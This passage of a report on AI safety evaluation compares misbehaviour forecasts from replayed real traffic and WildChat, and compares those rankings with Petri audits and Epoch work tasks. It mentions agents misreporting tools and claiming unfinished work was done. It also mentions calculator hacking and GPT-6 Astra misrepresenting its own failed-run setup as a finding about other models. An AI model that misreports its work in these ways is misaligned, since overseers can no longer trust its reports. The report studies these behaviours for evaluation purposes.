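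Real prompts therefore don't give an accurate forecast if the surrounding system is wrong. This fits the evidence that adding a published system prompt to an API call doesn't reproduce a chatbot. But all the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 traffic came from a period of less than four months. Changes in prompts could matter far more after a release that adds a major feature, because people would start asking for things the old conversations don't contain.

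Behaviour rates in real traffic also change while the model stays the same. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. So a forecast that is accurate one week may be wrong in another. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error.

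The method may also work for agents. Replays of GPT-5.4's coding sessions inside OpenAI, with a model simulating the tools' responses, produced rates of misbehaviour roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. Because GPT-5.4 was replaying its own traffic, this test shows that the simulation was realistic but doesn't show that the method can forecast how a new agent will behave.

### WildChat as a public substitute

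Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could take their place. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of how often behaviours occur in real traffic were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. For a behaviour with a real rate of 40 per 100,000, an error of that size would put the WildChat estimate at about 98 or 16 and the ChatGPT forecast at about 70 or 23.

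That is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Predictions based on it were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model hid its uncertainty or knew that a claim was false. When the graders worked without it, the mean error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

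Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate analysis that added the older models o3 and GPT-5 and tracked 19 behaviours, so its figures differ from those above. WildChat rates and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When they ranked the models on each behaviour, the WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

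In one analysis, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although people wrote those prompts well over a year before the model's release. Old prompts can evidently reveal a new fault if the fault doesn't depend on new kinds of request.

Predictions were much worse for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misreporting tools and claiming to have completed unfinished work. They put the errors for these at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that gap, since nearly all the predictions were within a factor of 11. Predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, as one would expect from a collection of mostly short chats.

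OpenAI has compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic. WildChat users were also talking to OpenAI's models, so their conversations may be a less reliable guide to how people use Claude or Gemini. Other developers could test this by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for.

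They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Unlike ordinary chats, Petri's invented conversations are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Yet for the 11 models in both sets of results, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement but don't know which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts, handling refusals badly or going along with too much. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

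The second explanation seems easier to test. Researchers could recalculate the Petri ranking using only its most serious behaviours and check whether it still matched the WildChat ranking. If it didn't, the WildChat ranking would be measuring everyday faults.

Release dates may also explain some of the agreement, because both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time. A stricter comparison would use models released at about the same time.

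Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may also have favoured models from its own company. When they ranked all 15 models again with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so the check doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share. Another weakness is that Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some models' names from their release dates, because some points on the published Petri chart had no labels.

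The result shows that a test with invented conversations and a test with real prompts can agree on a ranking. But neither ranking comes from real use of all these models, so the models might rank differently by misbehavior with their own users.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Tests of ability can also give misleading rankings of models. The research organisation Epoch AI has compared its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, with models' performance on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the output against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

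Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks in the October round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), although the index had put GPT-6 Astra ahead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

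GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A typical benchmark would miss this mistake because the testers choose such settings themselves.

The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, large differences on two or three tasks could explain a 17-point gap in the average. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the scores cover only work that is still hard for models. And the tasks reflect one research organisation's needs, which differ from what most people ask a chatbot to do.

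### Findings that didn't transfer

Some researchers use the same scoring method for invented and human-written input, which the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash didn't do. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a test of emotional support that used both invented scenarios and 30 recorded conversations between people. In the conversations, models wrote the supporter's messages, while the other person's messages stayed as recorded.

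All three models that took both tests scored lower on the recorded conversations, by 0.94 points on average. GPT-5.4 Pro fell from 8.82 to 7.29. The paper concludes that messages from people are harder to respond to than invented ones. The scores may also have fallen because the people had been answering a different supporter, so their messages may not fit what the model has just written. The two rankings agreed moderately, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence.

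Results from one realistic test may not hold in another. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares contrived tests of social bias, which it calls "trick tests", with measurements in more realistic writing tasks. Bias in one realistic use was largely uncorrelated with bias in another. If so, no single test could predict bias in every use, even if its prompts were natural, and a company would have to measure bias in the use it plans to offer.

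A method for studying models can also work in the laboratory but fail on natural behaviour. Interpretability tools use a model's internal activity to help explain what it does. Researchers often test these tools by training a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and seeing whether a tool helps an investigator find it. Several tools have passed these tests.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three of those tools on behaviours that arose without such training, mostly in replies to WildChat prompts. An investigating model read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions of investigating models from any of the three model families tested.

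One likely reason is that an implanted quirk leaves unusual traces. If a model is hiding the word "moon", a tool may detect that concept even though the conversation never mentions it. A natural behaviour more often depends on something already in the prompt, such as the misleading names in Gemma's script. The tools usually detected both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The link appeared explicitly in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

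The comparison isn't perfect, because the investigator's task changed along with the behaviours. A tool could help find a hidden quirk without helping predict the effect of an edit, or vice versa. The investigator also couldn't use the tools to alter the model's internal activity, which ruled out some of the most direct ways to test a cause.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar drop for a method from Hase and Potts (2026), which was meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect the real causes of its answers. The method gained 35 points when the researchers had planted a hint in the question, but only two points on more general benchmark questions.

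Transfer from real prompts to artificial ones worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how each model's own replies would change when a prompt was edited, using mostly real prompts. Both models also became better at predicting the effects of editing Petri's invented conversations and of removing planted hints, although their training had included neither.
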